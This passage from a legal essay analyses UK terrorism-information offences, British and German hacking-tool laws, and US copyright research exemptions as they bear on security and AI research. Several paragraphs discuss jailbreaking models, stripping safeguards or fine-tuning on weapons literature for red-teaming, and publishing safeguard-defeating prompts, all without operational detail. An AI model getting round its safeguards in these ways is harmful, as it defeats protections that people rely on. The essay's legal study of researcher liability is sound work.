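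Section 57 of the same Act comes closer to requiring a terrorist purpose. It makes it an offence to possess any article, including a document, in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that the possession is for a purpose connected with terrorism. It is a defence for the defendant to show that he had no such purpose. Both sections can cover a bomb manual, and this overlap led the Court of Appeal to misread the section 58 defence.

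### Which excuses are reasonable

In *K*, the Court of Appeal treated any purpose other than assisting terrorism as a reasonable excuse under section 58, even if the purpose was otherwise unlawful. On that reading, a man who kept notes on explosives for a bank robbery would have an excuse. Before the ruling, J, whose case later went to the House of Lords, had pleaded guilty to four section 58 charges. He had kept several hundred hours of recordings and several thousand pages of documents, according to 5KBW, the chambers of the barristers who prosecuted him. Some of the material had an express terrorist purpose, but under *K* it seemed he might have had a defence.

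G, a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia, had collected information in his cell about explosives and drawn a plan of an army reserve centre. He said he did this to provoke the prison staff, who he believed were whispering about him, and a psychiatrist accepted that he had acted because of his illness. If *K* was right, he had an excuse, because provoking the staff was not a terrorist purpose.

The House of Lords ruled that G had no defence under section 58. According to LCCSA's *R v G : R v J (2009)* (2009), the defences in sections 57 and 58 are worded completely differently, and the Court of Appeal had been wrong to treat them as much the same. Under section 57, a defendant can escape conviction by showing that he had no terrorist purpose. Under section 58, his reason must also be one that a jury could regard as objectively reasonable. Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J [2009] UKHL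 13* notes the judges' view that G's schizophrenia "could not make reasonable what was unreasonable".

The judgment is hard on G, who seems to have been more ill than dangerous. For researchers, it makes motive relevant again, which American courts have mostly refused to do in secrecy cases. Under section 58, a jury can consider why the accused had the material and whether that reason was good enough. Someone who wanted to understand terrorism has a better reason than someone who wanted to annoy a guard, though neither wanted to help a terrorist. But people have to guess beforehand which reasons a jury will accept, and section 58 does not mention even an obvious one like curiosity.

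In 2019 Parliament widened the offence and clarified the defence. The government had first proposed to punish people who viewed terrorist material online three or more times, so that the offence would cover people who streamed it without saving a copy. Parliament dropped the three-view minimum. Under the amendment set out in Better Regulation's *Obtaining or viewing material over the internet*, a person now commits the offence if he "views, or otherwise accesses" the information on the internet, so a single visit to a page can be enough.

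The same 2019 amendment lists some cases in which a person has a reasonable excuse. One is that he did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document was likely to contain information of the prohibited kind. This is less generous than it looks, because the House of Lords had already required the prosecution to prove knowledge of the contents in possession cases. The 2019 excuse is unavailable to anyone who had "reason to believe", even if he never thought about it. A student who opens a file with an alarming title may have to argue about which rule applies.

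The other listed excuse covers a defendant who acted "for the purposes of" work as a journalist or academic research. As drafted, this is stronger than a general appeal to reasonableness. If the jury accepts that a historian was doing academic research, she has an excuse, and the jury doesn't ask whether the research was worthwhile. But the words do not obviously cover an independent red-teamer or an employee testing a model for the company that built it. Either might still persuade a jury that their work was a reasonable excuse, since the list is not exhaustive, but they cannot be sure of that in advance.

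### Who has to prove the excuse

A researcher who relies on the defence in section 58 only has to produce enough evidence to make her excuse, that she was doing research, a real issue in the trial. The jury must then assume that she had the excuse unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. Read alone, section 58 seems to require her to convince the jury, because it describes the defence as one for the accused "to prove", but section 118 changes the meaning of those words.

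If a doctoral student produces her approved research proposal and her supervisor confirms it, prosecutors must then prove that the research was a pretext or that she kept this manual for some other reason. At that stage the defence protects her about as well as an element of the offence would. But if she stays silent and calls no evidence, prosecutors need not address the possibility that she was doing research.

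Prosecutors often try to disprove an innocent explanation with what Hall calls "mindset material", the other political or violent content on a defendant's devices. The judge may admit it if it is more useful than prejudicial. Hall warns that inferring what children really think from what they look at online may need particular care. Researchers' views are similarly hard to infer, because someone who studies neo-Nazis will have a lot of neo-Nazi material on their computer.

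Before the 2019 amendment, one jury considered something close to an academic excuse. Joshua Walker, a student at Aberystwyth University, had travelled to Syria and joined a Kurdish militia fighting Islamic State. After he returned, police found part of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, an old collection of instructions for weapons and drugs, in his room. He said he had printed it for a student society's role-playing game about managing a terrorist crisis. Prosecutors charged him under section 58 but did not claim he had planned an attack. The jury at Birmingham Crown Court acquitted him in October 2017.

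English juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure that the jury accepted his excuse, and its verdict does not bind later courts. Terence Brown offered a commercial excuse for selling discs of similar manuals over the internet, but a jury convicted him. In 2011 the Court of Appeal rejected his argument that freedom of expression protected the business. No reported trial appears to have been decided on the 2019 wording about journalism and academic research. This may be because the wording works and prosecutors leave journalists and researchers alone, but the limits of "academic research" remain undefined.

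### The Nottingham arrests

In May 2008, between the rulings in *K* and *G*, police arrested two men at the University of Nottingham. Rizwaan Sabir was a master's student researching militant Islamist groups. He had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US Justice Department website and emailed it to a friend, Hicham Yezza, who worked at the university and edited a political magazine. A colleague found the file on Yezza's computer and told the university's managers, who called the police.

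The police held both men for six days and released them without charging them over the document. The authorities then detained Yezza on an immigration matter. Sabir sued, and in 2011 Nottinghamshire Police paid him £20,000 to settle the claim.

Sabir had a very strong excuse for having the manual. His research was on its subject, his teachers could confirm this, and the American government had published the file. At trial, section 118 would have required the prosecution to disprove his excuse. It did not prevent his arrest and detention, because police do not need to disprove a defence before they arrest someone. Under the 2000 Act, they may arrest anyone they reasonably suspect of being a "terrorist", a term that includes anyone who has committed the section 58 offence. In 2008, they could then hold him for up to 28 days without charge.

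The special terrorism arrest power now allows up to 14 days' detention without charge, and police mostly use their ordinary powers. Hall reports that only 18 of the 219 terrorism-related arrests in 2023 were made under the special power. But eight people were held for six to eight days that year, and police released four of them without charge.

The 2019 wording would give an officer in a case like Sabir's a good reason to telephone the student's supervisor on the first morning, but would not require him to. If Parliament had made research an exemption instead of a defence, the officer would have needed grounds to suspect that the exemption did not apply before he could suspect an offence. He might still have had those grounds, because Sabir had shared the manual with a friend, an administrator who was not taking part in the research. Sharing files with friends is normal in a university,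 but it is also the sort of detail that makes an investigator suspicious.

### Passing the information on

Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 sets a different test for people who sell, lend, post or otherwise circulate a "terrorist publication". The prosecution must prove that the distributor intended to encourage terrorism or to assist in committing or preparing it, or was reckless about whether their conduct would have either effect. The maximum sentence is also fifteen years.

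The definition of a terrorist publication gives technical authors some further protection. Information useful to terrorists meets it only if at least some readers are also likely to understand that the author included it, or the distributor supplied it, wholly or mainly because it would be useful to them for terrorism. A court must consider the whole publication and the circumstances in which the accused distributed it. A paper on how to repair a safeguard should therefore fall outside the definition, although a technical passage from it could meet the definition if someone posted it without comment in a terrorist chat group.

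Oddly, a person who publishes dangerous information commits the section 2 offence only with a guilty state of mind about terrorism, but a person who just keeps it can commit the section 58 offence without one. Most publishers also possess what they publish, so they must comply with both laws. Section 2 has a defence for someone who distributes material without endorsing it, such as a journalist quoting propaganda, but the defence covers only material that encourages terrorism, not useful information. Section 2 also lacks section 58's wording on journalism and academic research. A researcher charged with spreading useful information would therefore have to rely on the definition and on showing that she was not reckless.

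Parliament did create one publishing offence that requires no intent or recklessness about terrorism. Section 58A, added in 2008, covers information useful to terrorists about members of the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. According to Better Regulation's *Offences relating to information about members of armed forces etc*, the offence applies to anyone who "publishes or communicates" such information, again with a defence of reasonable excuse. It covers only information about particular people, so a general ban on AI information built the same way would restrict far more speech.

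### What the Reviewer recommended for generative AI

In January 2024 Hall posed as a member of the public and talked to extremist chatbots on character.ai. He then called for new laws, writing that it was hard to identify anyone who could be legally responsible for what a chatbot said, as LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024) reported. He was more cautious when he later analysed the question in more depth, in an annex to his report on 2023. He knew of only one British case in which someone had discussed an attack with a chatbot, and he had not heard of any chatbot built to radicalise people.

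Hall concluded that existing law already covers most practical help with attacks. If a chatbot gives someone advice on driving a vehicle into pedestrians on a bridge, the answer can be section 58 information. He also argues that a model specially adapted to supply attack plans is itself prohibited information, even before anyone asks it a question. But proving possession would be difficult when the user reaches the model through a website and never holds a copy. He expects section 58 prosecutions to decline if people can ask a chatbot instead of keeping a manual.

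His argument about adapted models creates a problem for safety testing. To find the worst a model could do, researchers sometimes remove its safeguards or train it further on dangerous subjects. Removing the safeguards probably does not adapt a model specially for terrorism, but training it on weapons literature comes much closer to doing so. The researcher would then need a reasonable excuse for as long as she kept the model on her server.

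Hall does not want terrorism law to cover building a general-purpose model without enough safeguards, because he considers it too remote from any attack. He takes the same view of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), unless someone does it "specifically to enable terrorism content to be generated". That exception would catch vandals and terrorists, but a red-teamer checking whether a model will write a bomb manual is also trying to make it generate terrorism content, and differs from them only in what she intends to do with the result.

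The Serious Crime Act 2007 raises a further problem because it punishes people who assist a crime they believe someone will commit, even if nobody does. Parliament excluded several terrorism offences from this rule because they already apply at an early stage, but it did not exclude section 58. In Hall's example, a person who creates a model to write bomb manuals, believing that somebody will use it, commits an offence. A publisher who believed that some reader would save her instructions without an excuse might also commit one. She could argue that she acted reasonably, which is a defence under the Act. Hall sees a clear risk that the Act criminalises too much conduct, although prosecutors rarely use it.

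He then tried to draft a new offence and explained why the obvious version would not work. Britain already has offences of making or supplying hacking tools, and Parliament could similarly punish anyone who makes or supplies an AI model intending it to generate terrorist content. One difficulty is that English law can treat a person as intending a result he knows is virtually certain. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users can be virtually certain that a few of them will make it produce such content. Under the American *Model Penal Code*, the developer would have acted knowingly but not purposely, but an English court could find that he intended the result. A British ban that relied on "intends" would therefore protect people with large audiences less than an American reader might expect.

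Hall preferred a narrower offence covering programs specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thought it would be very difficult to prove that anyone had designed a chatbot to produce the small range of statements that count as terrorism offences, while hatred covers most of what terrorist propaganda contains. The words "specifically designed" would exclude general-purpose models but might not protect a researcher who builds a hateful chatbot to train a filter. Hall left open what defences a new offence should have. Britain has since chosen a different approach for child abuse material, authorising testers in advance to check whether image models can produce it.

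The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replied in December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025). She accepted that terrorism law is difficult to apply to developers and data engineers, and agreed to include Hall's recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation. She did not commit to the hatred offence, offer a draft or give a date.

In his next report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, published in April 2026, Hall (2026) worried about the section 58 design spreading. He pointed out that an immigration bill then before Parliament borrowed the offence of possessing useful material to tackle people-smuggling. Parliament had accepted an unusually broad offence because terrorism is unusually serious, and Hall feared that such measures would become normal for general crime. He added that no equivalent of the Independent Reviewer oversees the immigration version.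 A legislature that copied section 58 for AI information would need to decide who would oversee the new offence.

Mahmood promised a formal response to this report in due course (Mahmood, 2026, *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*). Rupert Jones succeeded Hall in November 2026. *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website* announces a government-commissioned review of the offence of encouraging terrorism, but not one of section 58.

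## Hacking-tool offences in Britain, Germany and international treaties

Security testers and criminals often use the same programs. A network scanner, for example, shows which services a computer is running, which can help an administrator find weak points to close or an intruder find a way in. Over the past 25 years many governments have tried to ban attack tools without taking them away from defenders.

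These laws matter to people who publish security research because a report of a flaw often comes with a proof of concept, a short program that shows the flaw is real. The program makes the flaw harder for a manufacturer to deny and can help owners check whether a repair has worked, but it also saves a thief some effort.

### What the treaties require

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to punish unauthorised access to computers, interception of data, and damage to data or systems. Article 6 also requires them to punish people who make, sell, distribute or otherwise make available the tools for these offences, including passwords.

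Article 6 covers a program only if someone designed or adapted it "primarily for the purpose of committing" a hacking offence. The supplier must also intend someone to use it to commit such an offence. The treaty's explanatory report describes the design test as a reasonable compromise that "alone will usually exclude dual-use devices". Germany's constitutional court drew on this passage in a ruling on the national hacking-tool offence, *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009).

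Under its second paragraph, Article 6 creates no liability for people who are not acting to commit a hacking offence, such as those doing authorised testing or protecting a computer system. Publishing a program to warn owners ought to qualify too, since the purpose is protective, but the paragraph does not mention publication. The paragraph limits what the treaty obliges states to punish. It does not protect anyone directly, and states remain free to punish more, as Britain does.

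The United Nations adopted its Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Article 11, on "misuse of devices", follows the Budapest text closely, with the same design test, intent requirement and statement about authorised testing. An article on prevention encourages states to recognise the contribution of security researchers, but only as far as their laws allow. Critics mainly worry about governments with poor human rights records, which would decide for themselves what counts as authorised.

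The UN treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs forty ratifications to enter into force. It probably did not have them by the end of 2026, since the Budapest Convention needed only five and still took more than two and a half years. Governments are preparing for it, though. The European Commission proposed that the European Union join (*Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Malaysia's parliament has passed a bill meant to satisfy both treaties, according to *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better* (Sallehuddin and Rahim, 2026).

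### Britain's belief standard

In 2006, Parliament added section 3A, which covers hacking tools, to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The current text punishes anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article "intending it to be used" for a hacking offence, which is close to the treaty. But a second offence punishes anyone who supplies an article "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit or help with a hacking offence, even if the supplier doesn't want this to happen and nobody designed the article for crime. The maximum sentence is two years.

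The section defines "article" to include "any program or data held in electronic form", according to the copy of the statute in UNODC's *3A Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*. A text file describing how to exploit a flaw is data, so the offence can cover a written explanation as well as software.

The word "likely" is a particular problem for people who publish to the world. If ten thousand people download a program and three of them use it to break into computers, any one copy is very unlikely to help a criminal, but the program as a whole has helped three. The Act does not specify whether a court should consider the single copy or the whole program. If it is the whole program, a larger audience makes criminal use more likely, even when almost everyone in it is honest.

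The Crown Prosecution Service has tried to narrow the offence. In *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, it says that the supplier must have believed criminal use was likely and that "mere suspicion is not enough". It asks prosecutors to consider what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. It contrasts a program circulated to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with one posted openly.

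It also tells prosecutors to ask whether someone developed the article solely to commit a hacking offence, whether it is on wide commercial sale through legitimate channels, whether many people use it lawfully, and how many computers already have it installed. These questions work well for an established product such as a commercial password-recovery program. A new proof of concept fails most of them because, when it is published, nobody has installed it and it is not on sale, so its author has to rely on the question of why she developed it.

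Prosecutors seem to use section 3A mainly against people who also carry out cyberattacks. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of Lewys Martin, who was sentenced to two years after flooding the websites of two universities and a police force with traffic and pleading guilty to tool and hacking offences. This is reassuring for researchers, but it depends on prosecutors' discretion, because section 3A has no defence for research and the guidance does not change the wording of the offence.

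### Germany's purpose test

Germany introduced its tool offence, section 202c of the criminal code, in August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares a hacking offence by making, obtaining or distributing passwords or "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an act". The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison and is now two.

The scope of the offence depended on what it means for a program to have a purpose, and the government gave confusing answers. In its notes on the draft law, it explained that a program was covered if crime was one of its objective purposes, even if it had others. Read literally, that could include a great many testing tools. When the upper house of parliament objected, the government replied that dual-use tools fell outside the offence. The Bundestag's legal committee added that courts should follow the Budapest Convention and apply the offence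 only to programs designed primarily for hacking. But the Bundestag passed the draft unchanged, so none of these assurances appeared in the statute.

Researchers were alarmed, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, described great uncertainty among companies, researchers and employees. It argued that nobody can assign a program a single purpose, because the purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. It added that defenders have to keep and study real attack software, while criminals can still download theirs from abroad. The security specialist Christoph Wegener (2008) was calmer. In a talk, he told his audience not to panic, to define security audits clearly and not to advertise anything as a break-in tool, but he left open what would happen to someone who passed tools to strangers.

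Three people challenged the law in the constitutional court. One managed a firm that broke into companies' networks at their request, sometimes using malicious software from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a computing professor in Berlin, gave security tools to his students and posted them on his website, where anybody could download them. He knew that a few students had misused the tools, and he had told them to stop. The third used the Linux operating system and feared that installing a common network scanner had made him a criminal.

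In May 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) declined to hear complaints against the country's hacking-tool offence because the offence did not cover the activities the complainants described. That reasoning gave them most of what they wanted. Such a refusal does not formally bind other courts, but its reasoning is very influential.

The judges held that section 202c covers a program only if its developer wrote or modified it with the intention of using it for hacking offences, and only if that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or in a sales policy and advertising aimed at illegal uses. A program is not covered just because it is suitable for hacking, even especially suitable. The judges consulted dictionaries and found that a purpose is something a person is trying to achieve. Punishing people over programs that were merely suitable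 would stretch the statute beyond its words, which the German constitution forbids in criminal law.

This partly answers the Chaos Computer Club's objection. Even if a program has no purpose of its own, the person who wrote it had one, and a court can look for evidence of it. The US Justice Department similarly suggested in 1997 that a publisher's marketing could prove what a bomb manual was for. Requiring an outward sign of purpose also helps with Volokh's worry that jurors guess at a speaker's private aims, because a prosecutor can't prove what the program was for from the defendant's politics alone.

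The ruling protects people much less when the software really is malicious. The prosecution must then prove that the accused was preparing a hacking offence, to be committed by himself or someone else. Most German legal scholars think conditional intent is enough, and the judges assumed that they were right. A person has conditional intent if he expects that the result may happen and accepts it, even if he would prefer that it didn't. This is easier to prove than knowledge, which requires practical certainty, but it requires more than recklessness because he must accept the harm. A court needs concrete evidence that he accepted it, so that it does not punish someone who was only careless.

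On this basis the testing firm was not preparing a crime, because its clients had agreed to the tests. It could lawfully obtain malicious software, even from a dubious forum. The judges suggested that it keep records of its procedures and its clients' consent. But they warned that a person with lawful aims can still be guilty if he gives such software to people he has no reason to trust and accepts that some will misuse it. They thought it would be easy to infer this acceptance if he posted the software freely on the internet.

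The laws differ on what they cover and on what the supplier must have had in mind:

| Rule | Which programs it covers | What the supplier must have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences | Intent that someone use the program for one |
| Britain, section 3A(1) | Any | Intent that someone use the program for a hacking offence |
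| Britain, section 3A(2) | Any | Belief that such use is likely |
| Germany, section 202c | Those whose developer outwardly intended them for hacking offences | At least acceptance that someone may use the program for one |

### One program under both laws

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular home router that lets a stranger take control of it. She writes a short program that demonstrates this on a router she owns. The manufacturer issues a fix three months after she reports the flaw, and she then posts the program on a public website with instructions for owners to test their own routers. She knows many people never install fixes, and she expects a few criminals to use her program against them.

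A British prosecutor could make a case under section 3A(2) from those facts. She supplied an article, and she admitted believing that somebody would use it to break into routers. The prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that this made criminal use "likely". She posted it openly, which the Crown Prosecution Service treats as a warning sign, and it had no established lawful users. In her favour, she wrote it to demonstrate a flaw, and her instructions to owners show that she thought about lawful use. A sensible prosecutor would probably not charge her, but she could not be sure of that when she published. She might not be entirely safe under section 3A(1) either, because English courts can treat a person as intending a result they know to be virtually certain.

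In Germany the case should end much earlier, because section 202c does not cover her program. She did not write it to commit hacking offences, and nothing about its design or the way she distributed it suggests that she did. A court would not need to ask what she expected other people to do with it, even though her knowledge of her readers could convict her in Britain.

Now suppose that a criminal wrote the program, and she found it on a forum and posted an exact copy so that other defenders could study it. The British test would be the same as before. In Germany, the program would now count as one made for crime, and posting it for anyone to download would be evidence that she accepted its misuse. She could be guilty there of publishing code that she could have published lawfully if she had written it herself. This is an odd result, because the router's owner faces the same danger either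 way. It is a particular problem for people who study malicious software, who usually need to share criminals' original code. Sending the program to a vetted group of colleagues would be much safer in both countries.

If she publishes only a written account of the flaw, German law protects her more simply, because an article is not a computer program. In Britain, an electronic copy of the account is still "data held in electronic form", so the belief test still applies. This difference matters for AI because someone who finds a way round a model's safeguards often has only words to publish. Britain's offence would cover those words only if they helped someone commit a hacking offence, such as gaining access to a computer without permission.

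### Explicit protection for researchers

A narrow tool offence does not protect a researcher who tests somebody else's system without permission. In Britain, a person who deliberately gains access that he knows to be unauthorised commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, whatever his reasons. Glen Mangham, a student who broke into Facebook's computers, claimed he wanted to help the company improve its security, but he pleaded guilty and received eight months in prison. The Court of Appeal considered motive relevant only to his sentence, which it halved. Several countries have since written rules that let good-faith researchers avoid liability, while the United States has relied on copyright exemptions and prosecution policy.

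Belgium has one of the most detailed of these rules. It introduced a safe harbour in 2023 and set stricter deadlines in a law of April 2024. A researcher can look for flaws without the owner's permission if she has no fraudulent or harmful intent and does no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. She must send a first report to the owner and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority, within 24 hours of discovering it, and a full report within 72 hours. She needs prior consent from some sensitive public bodies, including the intelligence services, before testing their systems.

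The Belgian rule protects security testing, but a researcher may not publish the flaw she finds without the centre's consent. If she does, she loses her protection for the testing, though publishing is not automatically a crime. This gives the centre something close to a power of prior restraint over anyone who needs the safe harbour. The condition is reasonable while the flaw is being repaired. It is much harder to defend if the owner refuses to repair it and the centre still withholds consent, because the researcher must then choose between warning the public and keeping her immunity.

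Portugal changed its cybercrime law in 2025. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) reports that the state will not punish good-faith security work, even when done without explicit permission, if the researcher acts only to find vulnerabilities and reports them immediately. She may not install malicious software or flood a system with traffic, and she must delete any data she obtained within ten days of the repair. A researcher needs to know beforehand whether an exemption covers her, and these conditions are fairly easy to check. But they cover finding and reporting flaws, so a researcher who wants to publish an attack program could not safely rely on them.

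Germany's government drafted a similar rule in late 2024. It would have treated access to a computer as authorised if the researcher intended to find a flaw and report it to the owner, the manufacturer or the federal security agency, and the access was necessary to find it. The draft lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed. In April 2026 the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform in Britain, counted Germany among the countries that already protect researchers, but it is unclear whether a successor to the draft has become law. The 2024 draft would have protected testing, but section 202c and the 2009 ruling would still have governed publication.

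Britain has debated reform for longer but has made less progress. Ministers began a review of the Computer Misuse Act in 2021. Lord Holmes explains in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* (Holmes, 2026) that he and other peers proposed a legal defence in the Crime and Policing Bill because researchers risk legal action just for reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. The peers withdrew their amendments in committee, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*.

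One proposed text, in a document published by the UK Parliament, would have protected people who could prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or "justified as being in the public interest". This wording puts the burden of proof on the researcher. CyberUp's own proposal considers the researcher's intent and competence, whether the benefits of her work outweighed its harms, and whether she took reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The last two tests require her to judge consequences, and she cannot be sure a court will agree with her.

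A defence gives little protection to someone the police suspect by mistake, as the Nottingham arrests showed. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that officers came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after his research was wrongly linked to the worldwide WannaCry cyberattack of 2017.

In the King's Speech of May 2026, the government announced that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill. It promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals" but did not spell out a defence. The CyberUp Campaign called this a turning point and said the test was whether the bill contained "a clear, workable statutory defence". Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the current proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.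 The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, declined to tell the site how many of its staff hold chartered status. Judging by that question, protection may depend on a professional qualification, which would exclude many independent researchers.

In early December 2026 the reform was still a plan. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* said the National Security Bill would introduce a ban on some ransom payments. The similarly named National Security (State Threats) Bill had become law in July, but it is a separate measure, which MI5 (2026) describes as a set of powers against hostile foreign states and the groups that work for them.

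The British debate has focused much more on people who test systems than on people who publish what they find. In February 2026 the opposition asked for a review of whether researchers need a defence, and TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records that the request covered only unauthorised access. A defence limited to that offence would not help the researcher with the router, who tested only her own equipment. Her legal risk comes from section 3A, and unless the bill also changes that section, she will still depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge her.

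## American copyright and hacking law: exemptions for good-faith research

American security researchers also depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them, but Congress has given them some protection in copyright law. In 1998, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act made it illegal to open the digital locks that publishers put on films, music and software. Researchers who study these locks usually have to open them, and the Act makes exceptions for some research. The exceptions protect people who find a weakness much better than people who publish a way to exploit it.

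### A ban on acts and a ban on tools

The access ban forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* defines circumvention as decrypting, bypassing or disabling a measure without the copyright owner's authority. Even a measure that is easy to defeat controls access effectively if users ordinarily have to supply information, such as a password, or apply a process to get in.

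A separate ban covers tools. Nobody may make, provide or "otherwise traffic in" a technology that meets any one of three tests:

- Someone designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
- The supplier markets it, knowing that it is for use in circumvention.

The design test resembles the one for hacking tools in the Budapest Convention, but Congress left out the convention's requirement that the supplier intend a crime. The market test is harsh on researchers because a free program that demonstrates a flaw may have no commercial use. Only the marketing test depends on what the supplier knows. If the same rules applied to bicycle locks, a locksmith could be liable for handing out a pick he had made to prove that a lock was faulty, even if he hoped that only owners would use it.

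Most cases are civil. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and may claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act or device without proving a loss. A violation is a crime only if the person acts "willfully and for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain". A first offence carries up to five years in prison. The criminal offence probably doesn't cover an academic who gives her findings away, but this is less certain for a consultant whose clients pay for hers.

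### The research exceptions

According to a later U.S. Copyright Office report, members of Congress worried that the access ban would discourage legitimate work on encryption, so they wrote an exception for it. A researcher may break the encryption on a published work if she obtained her copy lawfully, needs to break it for her research, first tried in good faith to get permission, whether or not she received it, and violates no other law, including the federal hacking statute.

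A court deciding whether she qualifies must also consider three factors. One is whether she has relevant training, employment or experience, or is engaged in a legitimate course of study. Another is whether and when she told the copyright owner what she had found. The last is how she released her results. A release "reasonably calculated to advance the state of knowledge" counts in her favour, and one that facilitates infringement or a breach of security counts against her. A detailed public paper may do both. The way she publishes can therefore affect whether her earlier research was legal.

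The exception for security testing is narrower because it requires the authorisation of whoever owns or operates the computer. It would cover a researcher examining a router she owns, but to test a chatbot running on a company's servers she needs the company's agreement. The court must consider whether she used what she learned "solely to promote the security of the owner or operator" or shared it directly with the developer. Congress seems to have had in mind a consultant reporting to a client, which poorly describes a researcher who warns the public.

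Neither exception lets a researcher publish a tool freely. An encryption researcher may build a tool for her own work and give it to a collaborator or to someone checking her results. A security tester may distribute a tool for authorised testing, but only if it "does not otherwise violate" the tool ban, which removes much of the permission. The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) observed that supplying a tool seemed to be illegal even when the customer's use of it was lawful.

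### Felten and Corley

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, released music with hidden marks and invited the public to try to remove them. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported that they had succeeded within weeks. Claiming the prize money would have required them to keep their methods confidential, so they gave it up and wrote a paper for a conference in April 2001. Felten withdrew the paper after a recording industry lawyer warned him, shortly before the conference, that publication could expose his team to legal action under the Act.

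The industry then said it had never intended to sue. Felten asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that he could publish, and government lawyers argued that the Act did not prohibit what he wanted to do. He presented the paper at another conference that August, after a delay of several months. In November the judge dismissed his case because no real dispute remained, so the next researcher had no ruling to rely on.

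On the same day, 28 November 2001, a federal appeals court in New York ruled against Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. In 1999 the magazine's website had posted an article about DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, along with the program's code. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had written DeCSS with others, reportedly to play films on computers running Linux. Eight film studios sued Corley. When the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered him to take the code down, Corley linked to other sites that carried it. Kaplan then barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

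Corley said he was a journalist reporting a story, and that readers would not believe the program worked unless they could see it. Kaplan considered his motives irrelevant. He also thought Johansen's reasons for writing the program made no difference, because its function was to get past the lock. The encryption exception did not help Corley either, since he had done no research and had not tried to give the studios any results.

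The appeals court accepted that computer code is speech. But it reasoned that code can make a computer unlock a film almost at once, while a recipe has no effect until a person reads it and decides to act. Because the injunction targeted that function rather than any idea the code expressed, the court applied a less demanding constitutional test than it would have used for a ban on an opinion. It upheld the injunction in full.

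Kaplan had been more careful about links, because the threat of liability could make people afraid to link to any site with mixed content. He required clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the forbidden program was on the linked site, knew that it was unlawful to offer it, and linked in order to spread it. Corley was liable even under this test, because he had urged readers to copy the program as widely as they could. The appeals court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a test this strict.

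The outcomes of the two cases are consistent with American law protecting words but not code, but the cases also differed in other ways. Felten was a professor with a conference paper and a sympathetic government, while Corley ran a hackers' magazine and encouraged people to defy the studios. David Touretzky, a computer scientist who testified for Corley, displayed the same unlocking method on a university website in several forms, including a description in English, and the studios apparently never sued him. The distinction between text and code also works poorly for language models. A prompt that defeats a safeguard may be an ordinary English paragraph, but a reader can paste it into a chatbot and see the effect at once, much as he could run DeCSS.

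The criminal provision had its main test in the same period. In July 2001 FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at a conference in Las Vegas about weaknesses in electronic books. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed the books' restrictions. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail, and prosecutors later agreed to drop his case in return for his testimony. A jury acquitted the company in December 2002, after the judge told jurors they could convict only if it had known it was breaking the law. The wilfulness requirement worked as Congress intended, but only after Sklyarov had been jailed.

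Courts have not settled how the tool ban applies to academic writing. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, sued the government in 2016 over a book he wanted to publish on security research, which included code for getting round access controls. The government eventually conceded that the book would not violate the Act, so the appeals court in Washington did not have to rule on it. In 2024 the same court rejected a broader claim that section 1201 was unconstitutional on its face.

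### Exemptions that last three years

Congress expected the access ban to catch some harmless uses, so it allowed temporary exceptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress exempts people whom the ban would prevent from making lawful uses of particular kinds of work. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register recommends an exemption only if "the preponderance of the evidence" supports it (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), so petitioners have to show that they probably meet the conditions. The Librarian first exempted good-faith security research on a range of consumer devices in 2015 and has widened that exemption in later rounds.

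The Librarian can grant exemptions only from the access ban, not the tool ban, and nobody may use an exemption as a defence to a claim under any other provision. As a result, a researcher may be allowed to unlock a device even though nobody may sell her the program she needs to do it. If she writes the program herself, publishing it could still violate the tool ban. This limit makes some sense for copyright, because a tool released for research can also be used for piracy. But it means the exemption is most useful to people who can build their own tools, and does little to help others repeat their work.

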